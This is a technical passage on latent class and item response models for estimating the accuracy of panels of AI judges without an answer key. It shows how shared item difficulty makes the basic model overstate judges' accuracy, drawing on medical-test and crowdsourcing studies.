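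The same thing happens with medical tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that in people without the infection, other parasites may cause false positives on several tests at once.

### Three judges who are right 75% of the time

Now take three identical judges who are right 95% of the time on half the items and 55% of the time on the rest, whether the proposed answer is correct or wrong. Half of the answers are correct. The judges' average accuracy is 75%, so their average J is 0.50.

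All three judges agree on 55.75% of the items. If each judge had a 75% chance of being right on every item, they would agree on only 43.75%. The basic model can match the higher figure only by assuming the judges are more accurate, so it estimates their accuracy at 82%. With that estimate, it predicts the exact frequency of each of the eight verdict patterns, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error, even with a million items.

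To see where 82% comes from, let J be the judges' informativeness on a particular item. They accept a correct answer with probability (1 + J)/2 and a wrong one with probability (1 − J)/2, so the acceptance rate is J/2 above or below one half. For two judges, the product of these deviations is J²/4 in both cases. The covariance of their verdicts over all items is therefore

c = E[J²] / 4

Under the basic model, the covariance is θ(1 − θ) times the product of the two judges' J's, which is Ĵ²/4 here. (The three-judge formulas correctly estimate θ as one half, because the third moment is zero by symmetry.) Setting the two expressions equal gives

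Ĵ = √E[J²] = √(mean² + variance)

So the model recovers the root mean square of J instead of its mean. If J is 0.9 on easy items and 0.1 on hard ones, the root mean square is 0.64, which corresponds to an accuracy of 82%. Of the total covariance of 0.1025, the truth accounts for 0.0625 and shared difficulty for 0.04. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the journal version of Pepe and Janes's paper, says the three-test formulas "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

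The error is small when difficulty has little effect on judges' accuracy. If J averages 0.50, a standard deviation of 0.1 across items adds half a percentage point to the estimated accuracy, 0.2 adds two points, and 0.4, as in the example, adds seven. Very accurate judges also have less room to vary across items. This may be why Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, found that getting the correlations between tests right mattered less when sensitivities were high.

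The worst case is a shared false belief, because squaring J removes its sign. Carro and colleagues told a model judge to hold a true or a false belief, and its J was 0.87 with the true belief and −0.84 with the false one. Three judges who shared those beliefs, and otherwise erred independently, would be right about 51% of the time, but the basic model would estimate their accuracy at 93%.

The model also underestimates how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. When the three 75% judges all accept an answer, the model estimates a 1.0% chance that the answer is wrong. The real chance is 8.2%, because most unanimous mistakes occur on hard items, where each judge is wrong 45% of the time. A team that skips expert review of unanimous verdicts would let through about eight times as many errors as it expected.

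### Spencer's theorem

Besides shared difficulty, a mismatch between the hidden classes and the truth can make a latent class model too optimistic. The model sorts items into the two classes that best explain the verdicts, whether or not those classes match the truth, and the analyst then calls one "correct" and the other "wrong". Spencer gives this explanation, which extends a 1988 result by Uebersax, in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (2008; journal version *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Diagnostic and Other Classifiers*, 2012).

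The theorem has two conditions:

1. In the model, no judge has a negative J.
2. Once an item's hidden class is fixed, knowing whether the answer is really correct doesn't help to predict the verdicts.

If both hold, the judges' true error rates are at least as high as the model's estimates. Some wrong answers belong to the class that judges mostly reject, and others to the class they mostly accept. The true rate of accepting wrong answers is therefore a weighted average of the acceptance rates in the two classes, so it can't be below the lower of the two, which is the model's estimate. The same argument works for rejecting correct answers.

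Suppose the judges respond only to how convincing an answer looks, accepting 90% of convincing answers and 10% of unconvincing ones. Suppose also that 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong answers look convincing. The model separates the answers into convincing and unconvincing classes and estimates the judges' accuracy at 90%, while the true figure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Adding more judges would never reveal the error, because conditional independence holds within the hidden classes.

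Spencer cites two studies that could compare the model with a trusted reference. One gave three hearing tests to 666 people.

| Hearing test | Sensitivity by reference | Sensitivity by model | Specificity by reference | Specificity by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 84.1% | 59.9% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 76.2% | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 89.8% | 46.3% | 68.8% |

For the first test, J was 0.26 according to the reference and 0.71 according to the model. The gaps in the table are much larger than the one in the 75% example, but we can't tell from the table how much is due to shared difficulty and how much to hidden classes that don't match hearing loss.

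In the other study, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about failing or near-failing grades in three different ways, then checked the official records. The first question asked whether they had ever received a D or an F. Among those who had, 74% said so, but the model's estimate was 98%. This is probably because someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or would rather not mention it, gives the same false answer each time, so the model groups them with people who never got one.

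### Judges and juries

In criminal trials, as in AI oversight, nobody has an answer key and some cases are much harder than others. Spencer discusses data that Kalven and Zeisel collected in the 1950s, which include 411 trials for burglary or car theft with a verdict from both the judge and the jury. Gastwirth and Sinclair analysed these trials with Hui and Walter's two-population method, which requires the error rates to be the same for both crimes. They estimated that juries convicted 0.9% of innocent defendants and acquitted 19.2% of guilty ones. They estimated that judges convicted 0.0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points, and acquitted 1.2% of guilty ones.

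Spencer doubts that error rates are constant, because cases differ in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence. These differences can break the theorem's second condition. If they do, the truth may still help predict the verdict after the hidden class is fixed, and the simple theorem no longer applies.

Spencer therefore proves a version for models that let error rates vary with recorded features of the case and with an unrecorded influence, which could be difficulty. It has four requirements. The unrecorded influence must be unrelated to the truth, the hidden class and the recorded features. With these three fixed except for the truth, the truth must have no further effect on the verdict. Within each hidden class, the recorded features must be unrelated to the truth. Finally, the judge must do no worse than guessing at every value of the features. Then

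true false-conviction rate ≥ model's rate + min(0, A)

where A is the change in the model's rate if cases in the "innocent" class had the same mix of features as cases in the "guilty" class. A similar bound holds for false acquittals. An analyst can estimate A from the data, and if it isn't negative, the model's rate can only be too low.

Spencer applied this to 271 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona. Each judge recorded the verdict he or she would have given, and judges and juries rated the strength of the evidence on a three-point scale. The model estimated that juries convicted 25% of innocent defendants and that judges would have convicted 37%. A was −0.003 for juries, so their true rate should be about 25% or more. For judges, A was −0.18, which guarantees only that their true rate is at least 19%.

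The large difference from the earlier 0.9% doesn't measure the effect of ignoring difficulty, because the trials, crimes and decades also differ. Spencer also cautions that the 271 trials were not a random sample. The meaning of "innocent" is unclear too, because acquitting a guilty defendant is legally correct when there is too little evidence to convict.

The theorem concerns error from a mismatch between the hidden class and the truth. In the 75% example, all of the error comes from leaving difficulty out of the model. The hidden class can still match the truth there, because difficulty is unrelated to the truth. Spencer treats the two errors separately, and a real panel can have both.

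### When difficulty affects only correct answers

The symmetric example doesn't fit most of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, because difficulty lowered their sensitivity but had no consistent effect on their specificity. Suppose instead that half of the correct answers are easy and half are hard, and that three identical judges each accept 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, and reject 85% of all wrong answers. The three-judge formulas then give these results.

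| | True value | Basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 50% | 38% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 87% |
| Specificity | 85% | 81% |
| J | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The judges accept easy correct answers 95% of the time, hard correct ones 55% and wrong ones 15%, but the model allows only two groups. It puts many of the hard correct answers in the "wrong" group. The correct answers that remain are mostly easy, so the model overestimates sensitivity. When a judge rightly accepts one of the misplaced answers, the model counts it as a mistake and so underestimates specificity. As in the symmetric example, the model fits the verdicts of three judges exactly.

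Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, studied this kind of error, in which the two-state model leaves out a hidden state present in the data. They were motivated by the evaluation of rapid tests for the bacterial disease leptospirosis in Tanzania. They conclude that the omitted state can badly bias the estimated sensitivity, specificity and prevalence even though routine checks of the model's fit don't detect it.

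If the difficulty affects only some of the judges, the model can misestimate the accuracy of the others. Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 patients, half of them infected, who each had four blood tests and a laboratory culture. In one scenario, the sensitivity of all four blood tests varied together from patient to patient, and was between 48% and 78% for half the infected patients. The culture had the same sensitivity for every infected patient and a specificity of 99%. The basic model underestimated the culture's specificity, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8.3% of the 1,000 simulated data sets.

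Keddie and colleagues report that the estimated sensitivities of the blood tests were roughly right, but they compared the estimates with 65%, the sensitivity for the median patient. The average over all infected patients was about 63%, so an estimate of 65% slightly overstates average sensitivity. Cerullo and colleagues criticise the simulation for using an inefficient form of the more flexible models and only one prior for how strongly the tests depend on each other. These criticisms don't affect the result for the basic model, which ran without computational problems.

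A latent class model can underestimate the accuracy of an expert key in the same way if an analyst enters it as one more judge. With two of the 75% judges from the symmetric example and an expert who is right 95% of the time on every item, the model estimates the judges' accuracy at 82% and the expert's at 85%, so the expert's lead shrinks from 20 points to 3. The two judges share mistakes, so they agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and when the expert disagrees with them, the expert appears to be wrong.

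Still, treating an imperfect key as the truth can be worse. When Keddie and colleagues treated the culture as the truth, although it missed about a third of infections, they underestimated the blood tests' specificities by 10 to 20 points in every scenario. None of the 95% intervals for specificity contained the true value.

### Signs with four or more judges

With a fourth judge, the model can no longer fit everything. The symmetric example with four judges looks like this.

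| Verdicts | Actual share of items | Best fit of the basic model |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 47.4% | 43.3% |
| Three against one | 33.6% | 42.6% |
| Two against two | 19.1% | 14.1% |

Easy items produce more unanimous votes than the model predicts, and hard items produce more even splits, so votes of three against one are less common than predicted. The estimated accuracy is still 81%, so adding the fourth judge helps reveal the problem but does little to correct it.

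Real tests show part of the same pattern. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the results of five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients with fever in Thailand. The basic model predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five and 55 would test negative on all five, but the actual numbers were 69 and 60. A model that allowed the blood test results to be correlated within both the infected and uninfected groups predicted 65 and 58. Its specificity estimates for three of the four blood tests were also 10 or 11 percentage points lower. This second model may also be wrong, but the basic model clearly left something out.

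Whether an analyst notices the misfit depends mostly on the number of items. A common check is a chi-squared test, which compares the actual and predicted frequencies of every pattern of verdicts. In the symmetric example with four judges, this test needs about 350 items for an 80% chance of detecting the misfit at the usual 5% level. With 100 items, the chance is about 25%. If the judges are right on 85% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, instead of 95% and 55%, the test needs nearly 7,000 items, but the model then overstates accuracy by only two points. The example where difficulty affects only correct answers is more worrying, because the estimate of θ is 12 points too low and the test needs roughly 1,400 items to detect the misfit.

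Simulations of medical tests had similar results. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, based their simulations on three real data sets and found that tests for misfit have too little power at the usual sample sizes. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, generated 504,000 data sets with four medical tests, two of which had correlated results among ill patients. A chi-squared test detected the misfit in 51% of the data sets with 500 patients and 81% of those with 5,000.

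More data didn't improve the estimates themselves. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the basic model overstated the sensitivities of the correlated tests by a median of 9 points. The 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time overall, but only about 5% with 5,000 patients.

Finding out which judges are responsible is harder still. Analysts often compare the actual and predicted correlation for each pair of tests and blame the pair that fits poorly. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that this check flagged the correlated pair in 12% of data sets and the other two tests in 65%. In one typical setting, the correlated tests agreed on 87% of patients and the other two on 82%, while the model predicted 86% and 79%. The model had fit the strongest agreement by distorting its estimates of the error rates, so the misfit appeared in the other pair.

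When the same items are hard for all the judges, checking how often pairs agree may reveal almost nothing. In the four-judge example, every pair agrees on 70.5% of items, and the model predicts 69.3%. Applying the three-judge formulas to each trio doesn't help, because all four trios give the same wrong answer, 82%. Unanimous votes and even splits are much more informative.

The pairwise check did work in some of the settings Okkaoglu and colleagues tried, when the two uncorrelated tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones. In two such settings it flagged the right pair every time, and the estimates were nearly unbiased even before correction. This is a reason to include at least two strong reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated on an oversight panel. A single strong reviewer gives much less protection, as the example with one expert shows.

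### When the distortion runs the other way

Judges can also find different items hard. One judge might run a program but ignore its explanation, while another reads the explanation closely but never runs the program. Suppose half the answers they judge are correct, and three judges are each right 75% of the time. Judge 1 has a J of 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the rest, judge 2 has the reverse, and judge 3 has a J of 0.5 on every item.

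The first two judges now agree less often than their skill would suggest. The covariance of their verdicts within correct answers is −0.04 instead of +0.04. In the symmetric case, the three-judge formula becomes

Ĵ₁² = E[J₁J₂] × E[J₁J₃] / E[J₂J₃]

and similarly for the other judges. E[J₁J₂] is only 0.09, while the other two averages are 0.25. The model therefore estimates an accuracy of 65% for each specialist and 92% for the generalist. A team that chose its judges for their different strengths could end up dropping the specialists for no good reason.

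If the generalist were right 95% of the time, the formula would give it a J of 1.5, which is impossible. The model then couldn't fit the verdicts exactly, and even with only three judges, the analyst could spot the problem from an estimate stuck at its upper limit.

Spencer constructs an even more extreme reversal by violating the requirement that recorded features be unrelated to the truth within each hidden class. A single feature determines every verdict, and the model estimates a false positive rate near 100% when the true rate is 50%. Few real panels will look like this, but the example shows why an analyst must check the conditions before treating a latent class estimate as an upper limit on accuracy.

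Positive clustering is probably more common among AI judges, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges from different model families lost sensitivity on the same hard problems. But a mixed panel can have strong clustering between some judges and little or none between others. Cerullo and colleagues simulated tests whose correlations varied widely from pair to pair and found that a model with a single trait shared by all the tests sometimes did worse than the basic model.

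## Adding a difficulty term to the latent class model

If judges agree too often because they find the same items hard, we can add difficulty to the model as a second hidden variable. Each item then has an unknown truth and an unknown difficulty, and the judges' errors need to be independent only when both are held fixed. Medical statisticians did this by adding a "random effect" to the latent class model. Researchers who combine labels from crowds of online workers borrowed the idea from the theory of school exams.

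### A random effect shared by all judges

Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996), in *Random Effects Models in Latent Class Analysis for Evaluating Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, gave each patient a hidden number γ that influences every test the patient takes. In an oversight experiment, each item has a γ, and a judge's sensitivity on a correct answer is

Se(γ) = Φ(a + bγ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Across items, γ itself follows a standard bell curve, so a typical item has a γ of 0. The number a sets the judge's sensitivity on a typical item, and b sets how much sensitivity changes with γ. If b is 0, the constant-error assumption holds.

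The judge's average sensitivity over all correct answers is

Se = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

To see why, suppose the judge forms an impression equal to a + bγ plus random noise with variance 1, and accepts the answer if the impression is above zero. Variation between items adds b² to the variance, so the impression has mean a and variance 1 + b².

With a and b both equal to 1.5, sensitivity is 93% on a typical item but only 80% on average. The average is lower because an item one standard deviation easier than typical can raise sensitivity by at most 7 points, while an item one standard deviation harder lowers it by 43 points, to 50%. The judge's overall score should therefore be calculated with the second formula, not Φ(a).

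Two judges with these values both accept 71% of correct answers, compared with 64% if their errors were independent. The basic model attributes this extra agreement to skill, whereas here b accounts for it. This works only if the judges share one γ on each item. If each judge had a separate γ, their sensitivities would still vary, but their errors would no longer be correlated. Cerullo and colleagues found that the code behind *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021), a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, mistakenly used a separate γ for each test. They concluded that the study's results for the random-effects model can't be interpreted.

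Wrong answers have their own a and b, which determine how often the judge accepts them. If b is positive for both correct and wrong answers, a high γ makes any answer more likely to be accepted, so γ measures how convincing the answer looks. If we reverse the sign of every judge's b for wrong answers, a high γ makes any answer easier to judge correctly. The two versions predict the same verdicts because the bell curve is symmetric and no answer is both correct and wrong. The random effect therefore captures judges' tendency to err together, but not the reason for it.

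### Ability and difficulty

In item response theory, which comes from educational testing, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The simplest version is the Rasch model. For overseers, a right verdict takes the place of a right answer:

log odds of a right verdict = α − β

Here α is the judge's ability and β is the item's difficulty. The judges in the earlier example were right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, and the basic model estimated their average accuracy at 82% when it was actually 75%. Their accuracies on easy and hard items correspond to log odds of 2.94 and 0.20. An ability of 1.57 reproduces both if the difficulty is −1.37 for easy items and +1.37 for hard ones, since 1.57 + 1.37 = 2.94 and 1.57 − 1.37 = 0.20.

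An exam has an answer key, so the examiner knows which answers are right. Without a key, the truth of each item is one more unknown. Whitehill and colleagues tackled this in 2009 with a method called GLAD, which estimates labelers' abilities, the items' difficulty and the true labels together. GLAD multiplies where the Rasch model subtracts:

log odds of a right verdict = α × e

where e is the item's ease, a positive number close to zero for very hard items. An ability of 1 and eases of 2.94 and 0.20 reproduce the same 95% and 55%.

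GLAD and the additive (Rasch) model give different predictions for other judges. Suppose a weaker judge is right on 87% of the easy items. On the hard ones, the Rasch model predicts an accuracy of 30%, and GLAD predicts 53%. As items get harder still, the accuracy of every judge with positive ability approaches 50% in GLAD, which describes judges who start to guess when they no longer know the answer. In the Rasch model, accuracy falls below 50% and eventually approaches zero, as it would if hard items actively misled the judges.

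AI judges seem to do better than guessing on some kinds of hard problem and worse on others. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, J stayed above zero on hard mathematics problems but fell below zero on hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning. GLAD can't represent a J below zero on the hard items without treating the judges as worse than guessers on every item.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, combine several of these ideas. In their full model, the probability of a right verdict is

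λ + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−δ(α − β)))

Each judge has two abilities, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, so sensitivity and specificity can differ. Each item has three parameters. Its difficulty β works as before. Its discrimination δ sets how sharply the item separates able judges from less able ones. Its guessability λ is the accuracy that remains no matter how hard the item is. If λ is 0.5, accuracy can't fall below 0.5, so the additive model resembles GLAD on the hardest items.

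Han's formula includes simpler models as special cases. If every item has the same difficulty and discrimination and there is no guessing, the formula reduces to the Dawid and Skene model. If only discrimination varies and each judge has a single ability, it has the same multiplicative form as GLAD.

### How Han and colleagues fit the model

The full model has three unknown numbers for every item, often with only a handful of verdicts per item to estimate them from. Han and colleagues therefore use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. Their prior for difficulty is a standard bell curve, so it takes strong evidence to estimate that an item is extremely hard. The prior for discrimination is concentrated near 1, and the prior for guessability is centred on 0.5. The judges' abilities come from a common distribution that is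 also estimated, so data from the other judges helps estimate the ability of a judge with few verdicts.

As in the basic model, the likelihood sums over the two possible truths of each item. The program then draws thousands of plausible sets of values for all the other unknowns. The spread of these draws shows how uncertain each estimate is.

The model also needs a constraint to rule out the mirror-image solution in which every judge is systematically wrong. Han and colleagues require the sum of each judge's two abilities to be positive, which means that J is positive on an item of average difficulty. A judge with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 60% is exactly at the limit, because it accepts 40% of answers whether they are right or wrong. The constraint still allows misleading items. Without the guessing term, J is negative on any item whose difficulty exceeds the average of the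 judge's two abilities.

### Dental X-rays and crowd labels

Han and colleagues tried seven versions of the model on two well-known data sets. In the first, five dentists each looked for tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays. In the second, nearly 200 workers on the website Mechanical Turk decided whether one sentence followed from another, and each worker judged only some of the pairs.

They checked the models in two ways. A posterior predictive check uses the fitted model to generate artificial verdicts and compares them with the real ones. Leave-one-out cross-validation measures how well the model predicts a verdict left out of the fitting data.

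The Dawid–Skene model failed the first check on the X-rays because it predicted too many on which the dentists were divided and too few on which they mostly agreed. All three models with a difficulty term and separate sensitivity and specificity came much closer to the real votes. The version with difficulty and discrimination terms but no guessing term made the best predictions. Adding the guessing term made the fit more variable without improving it.

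Even with a difficulty term, models that gave each dentist a single ability, and so forced sensitivity and specificity to be equal, did much worse on both checks. This makes sense because one dentist may call every faint shadow decay while another may wait for an obvious hole. GLAD also gives each rater a single ability.

The version that worked best for the X-rays also predicted the crowd labels best, but none of the seven versions fitted the crowd labels well. Han and colleagues suggest this is because each crowd worker gave fewer labels and a larger share of the workers were careless. A panel of AI judges that all assess every item is more like the five dentists than the crowd workers.

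However, both checks test only the model's predictions of votes, and a model can predict votes well while being wrong about the truth. Five dentists can produce only 32 patterns of verdicts on an X-ray, and the model must estimate the same difficulty for every X-ray with the same pattern. Its estimate for a particular X-ray therefore comes mostly from the priors and the data on the other X-rays.

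### When most judges are misled

Suppose several judges with an ability of 1.57 assess a wrong answer with a difficulty of 3. Their log odds of rejecting it are 1.57 − 3 = −1.43, so each has an 81% chance of accepting it. They would accept a correct answer with a difficulty of 0.14 just as often, because their log odds of accepting it are 1.57 − 0.14 = 1.43. We therefore can't use the verdicts to tell a very hard wrong answer from a fairly ordinary correct one.

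The same match exists for every item when the judges are equally able. A wrong answer with difficulty β produces the same verdicts as a correct answer with difficulty 2α − β, so only the prior distinguishes them. Under the standard bell curve of Han and colleagues, a difficulty of 0.14 is about 90 times as likely as a difficulty of 3. If half of all answers are correct, the model will classify the wrong answer as probably correct and rate the judges as having done well on it.

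GLAD favors the majority even more strongly. If half of the answers are correct, it picks the side whose judges have the higher total ability, whatever the item's difficulty. It therefore treats a unanimous mistake as an easy item that everyone got right.

This affects the judges' scores as well as the labels. In the running example, suppose the judges were right on 45% of the hard items instead of 55%. Their average accuracy would be 70% instead of 75%, but every pattern of verdicts would be as common as before, however many judges there were. GLAD's assumptions rule out the 45%. The additive model allows it, but fitting that model to the verdicts would not show whether 45% or 55% was correct.

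Differences in ability among judges can help distinguish a correct answer from a misleading wrong one. Under the additive model, strong judges are less likely than weak judges to accept a misleading wrong answer and more likely to accept a correct one. If the weak judges accept an answer and the strong judges reject it, the answer is probably wrong, even if the weak judges are in the majority. This inference requires enough ordinary items to identify the strong judges, and it fails when they make the same mistake as the weak ones.

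Land and Bikel (2026) use this idea in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* to look for mistakes in answer keys. They collected answers from 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, including several on which models judge which of two responses is better. Their statistical model gives each question a ceiling, the probability that an arbitrarily capable model agrees with the key. For each question, they compare how well ceilings of 1 and 0 fit the answers. A ceiling of 0 fits better when more capable models agree with the key less often than less capable ones.

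Of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key, compared with 81.5% for GLAD and 91.5% for counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key. GPT-5.4 judged which keys were wrong after weighing responses from several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, both the method and the check on it can mark a correct key as wrong. Land and Bikel note that a low ceiling can mean a wrong key, an ambiguous question, or one that is too hard for even the best models.

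### Item response models of AI judges

Studies that apply item response theory to AI judges differ in whether they treat the truth as known. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) takes the truth from expert labels. In the study, 17 open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters graded school students' short answers to science questions, using five labels such as "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct". The paper fits a Rasch model to whether each grade matched the expert's, with an extra term for how well each model did on each question.

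The models' abilities were much easier to estimate than the difficulty of the student answers. When Cong and colleagues split the answers in half and estimated the models' abilities from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation above 0.99. When they split the models in half and estimated the difficulty of each answer from each half, the correlation was about 0.79. This is expected, because each model graded many answers but each answer had only 17 grades.

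On the hardest fifth of answers in one data set, the five models that Cong and colleagues describe in detail matched the expert 2% to 17% of the time, less than the 20% expected from choosing among five labels at random. The method causes part of this, because they ranked answers by difficulty using the same grades. But it can't explain all of it, because if each of the 17 models independently had a 60% chance of being right on every answer, accuracy on the fifth that looked hardest would still be about 43%. So the models share either mistakes or disagreements with experts who were themselves wrong.

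The models tended to default to "partially correct" on hard answers and to grade partially correct answers as correct. Harder answers also tended to be further in meaning from the reference answer. An accept-or-reject judge that behaves this way would have lower specificity on answers that are nearly right.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses no answer key. Seven model judges scored summaries, dialogues and images on rating scales, using four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. The hidden variable in the paper's statistical model is the quality of the summary, dialogue or image, and each prompt version counts as a separate measurement of it.

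This test shows whether a judge's scores stay stable under trivial changes to the prompt, but not whether they are right, since a judge that favors long summaries will do so in all four versions. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the judges that pass this test with human raters.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), another study without an answer key, bears directly on whether humans and models share the same difficulty term. It compared eight human raters with 17 open models on 1,600 summaries of news articles. The humans and models rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The study used a many-facet Rasch model, which explains each rating by the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and the aspect rated. In 2025, two research groups had used many-facet Rasch models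 to check how strict and consistent AI graders in education were.

Cong and colleagues measured the difficulty of judging a summary by how far ratings differed from the statistical model's predictions. Humans and AI models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which were hard to judge, with a correlation of 0.15. With only the three expert raters and the larger AI models included, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality, which was higher than before, and 0.09 for difficulty. Consistency with the article was harder for AI models to judge than for people, while coherence was harder for people.

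The true correlation for difficulty is probably higher, because eight ratings give a noisy measure of difficulty and three give an even noisier one. The measure also reflects disagreement rather than error, so a summary that misled every model in the same way would count as easy. Still, the result is a reason not to add an expert to a panel of AI judges and give them all the same γ.

### One judge, many verdicts

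Zhang and Martinez add a difficulty term for the case where a team has only one judge and asks it about each item several times. They count how many of the N verdicts on an item are acceptances. In the basic model, this count follows a binomial distribution, with one acceptance probability for all correct answers and another for all wrong ones. In their beta-binomial model, each item has its own acceptance probability, drawn from a beta distribution. The mean of this distribution is the judge's sensitivity for correct answers and its false acceptance rate for wrong ones.

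The difficulty term adds one parameter, ρ, which is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, given the truth. If ρ is 0, the judge has the same chance of being right on every item with the same true answer. If ρ is close to 1, the judge nearly always repeats its verdict on most items, whether or not it is right.

With three verdicts per item, there are too few frequencies to estimate ρ as well as the share of correct answers and the two error rates. Four verdicts are not always enough either. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, with a ρ of 0.5. Zhang and Martinez found that four verdicts per item would have exactly the same distribution if 25% of the answers were correct, and the judge accepted 38% of the wrong ones and rejected 5% of the correct ones, with a ρ of 0.71. Five verdicts are enough for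 almost all parameter values, at least with unlimited items.

The tests covered seven open models with three prompts and two sets of items, for 42 settings in all. Human labels served only to check the latent class model's estimates. The basic model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every setting, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value based on human labels.

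The beta-binomial model did much better than the basic model, whose intervals were narrow but wrong. On the balanced set of items, the beta-binomial intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-based value in 90% of settings. But they were 0.53 wide on average, more than half of the possible range. Intervals this wide mostly show how little we can learn from one judge's repeated verdicts.

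High correlation is the main obstacle. On the balanced set, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93. In simulations with 250 items, the beta-binomial model underestimated the total error rate by about 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by about 0.19 when ρ was 0.90, even with ten verdicts per item. If the judge always repeats its verdict, a wrong answer accepted ten times looks the same as a correct one accepted ten times.

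Asking the judge how hard an item is doesn't solve the problem, because models are apparently not very good at identifying the items they get wrong. Zhang and Martinez had the models rate difficulty from 1 to 5, and the ratings were only weakly related to actual errors, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.31. The ratings explained less than 15% of the excess variation between items for four of the six models that allowed the comparison.

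### Different models, same verdicts

A panel of three separate judges has a similar shortage of information, because the basic model already uses all seven free frequencies and leaves none for estimating a difficulty term. Beath (2017), in *randomLCA*, a guide to software for fitting random-effects models, notes that these models need at least four judges. Four judges supply 15 free frequencies, which is enough for the nine basic parameters plus one b that all judges share. Giving each judge a separate b for correct and for wrong answers brings the total to 17 parameters, so that version needs a fifth judge. Bayesian software will produce estimates with fewer judges, but they then depend on the priors for whatever the data can't determine.

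Adding more judges won't necessarily show which kind of difficulty term is right. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence between tests can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing model fit may not reveal which form is wrong.

Albert and Dodd's finite mixture model is one rival to the random-effects model. It assumes that some cases are so clear that every test gets them right, and that errors on the rest are independent. If a share η of correct answers is this clear and a judge accepts a share w of the others, the judge's sensitivity is η + (1 − η)w. According to Koukounari and colleagues, Albert and Dodd showed that the two models are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

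The running example shows how this can happen. Each row below describes four equally able judges who assess equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

| How difficulty affects the judges | Average accuracy | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 95% of half the items and 55% of the rest | 75% | 4.3% |
| Right on 95% of half the items and 45% of the rest | 70% | 9.7% |
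| All right on 31% of items, and each right on 69% of the rest | 79% | 1.4% |
| Guessing on 49% of items, and right on 95% of the rest | 73% | 6.4% |

All four rows predict the same shares of unanimous votes, three-to-one splits and even splits, apart from rounding, so no test of fit can distinguish them, even with a million items. But the last column would matter a great deal to a team that accepts unanimous verdicts without further review.

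Adding a fifth judge of the same kind wouldn't help, because the four rows would still predict identical frequencies. With six judges, some predictions would differ slightly. The first two rows would still match exactly, with 15.3% of items splitting three to three, compared with 13.7% in the third row and 15.4% in the fourth. Judges with different abilities would provide more information, as long as their differences are large enough to measure.

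The data may not even show that there are two classes. Beath analysed data on four indicators of a heart attack and found that a model with a single continuous scale, and no division into ill and healthy, scored better than the basic two-class model on a common measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity. Beath still assumed at least two classes. An oversight team has good reason to do the same because a program either works or doesn't, even though the verdicts may not support that division.

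A single shared γ also restricts which judges can err together. In the random-effects model, the correlation between the impressions of judges j and k, for answers of the same kind, is rⱼ × rₖ, where each r depends only on that judge's b. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are versions of one AI model, and judges 3 and 4 are versions of another. The correlation is 0.6 within each pair and zero between judges from different pairs. The correlations of 0.6 require all four r's to be nonzero, but the zero correlations require some of them to be zero, so no single γ can describe this panel.

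Cerullo and colleagues favour the more flexible latent class multivariate probit model. Each judge again accepts an answer if its impression is above zero, but each pair of judges has its own two correlations between their impressions, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. This model performed best overall in their simulations. The single-γ model did acceptably on data that fitted its assumptions but failed when correlations were very uneven.

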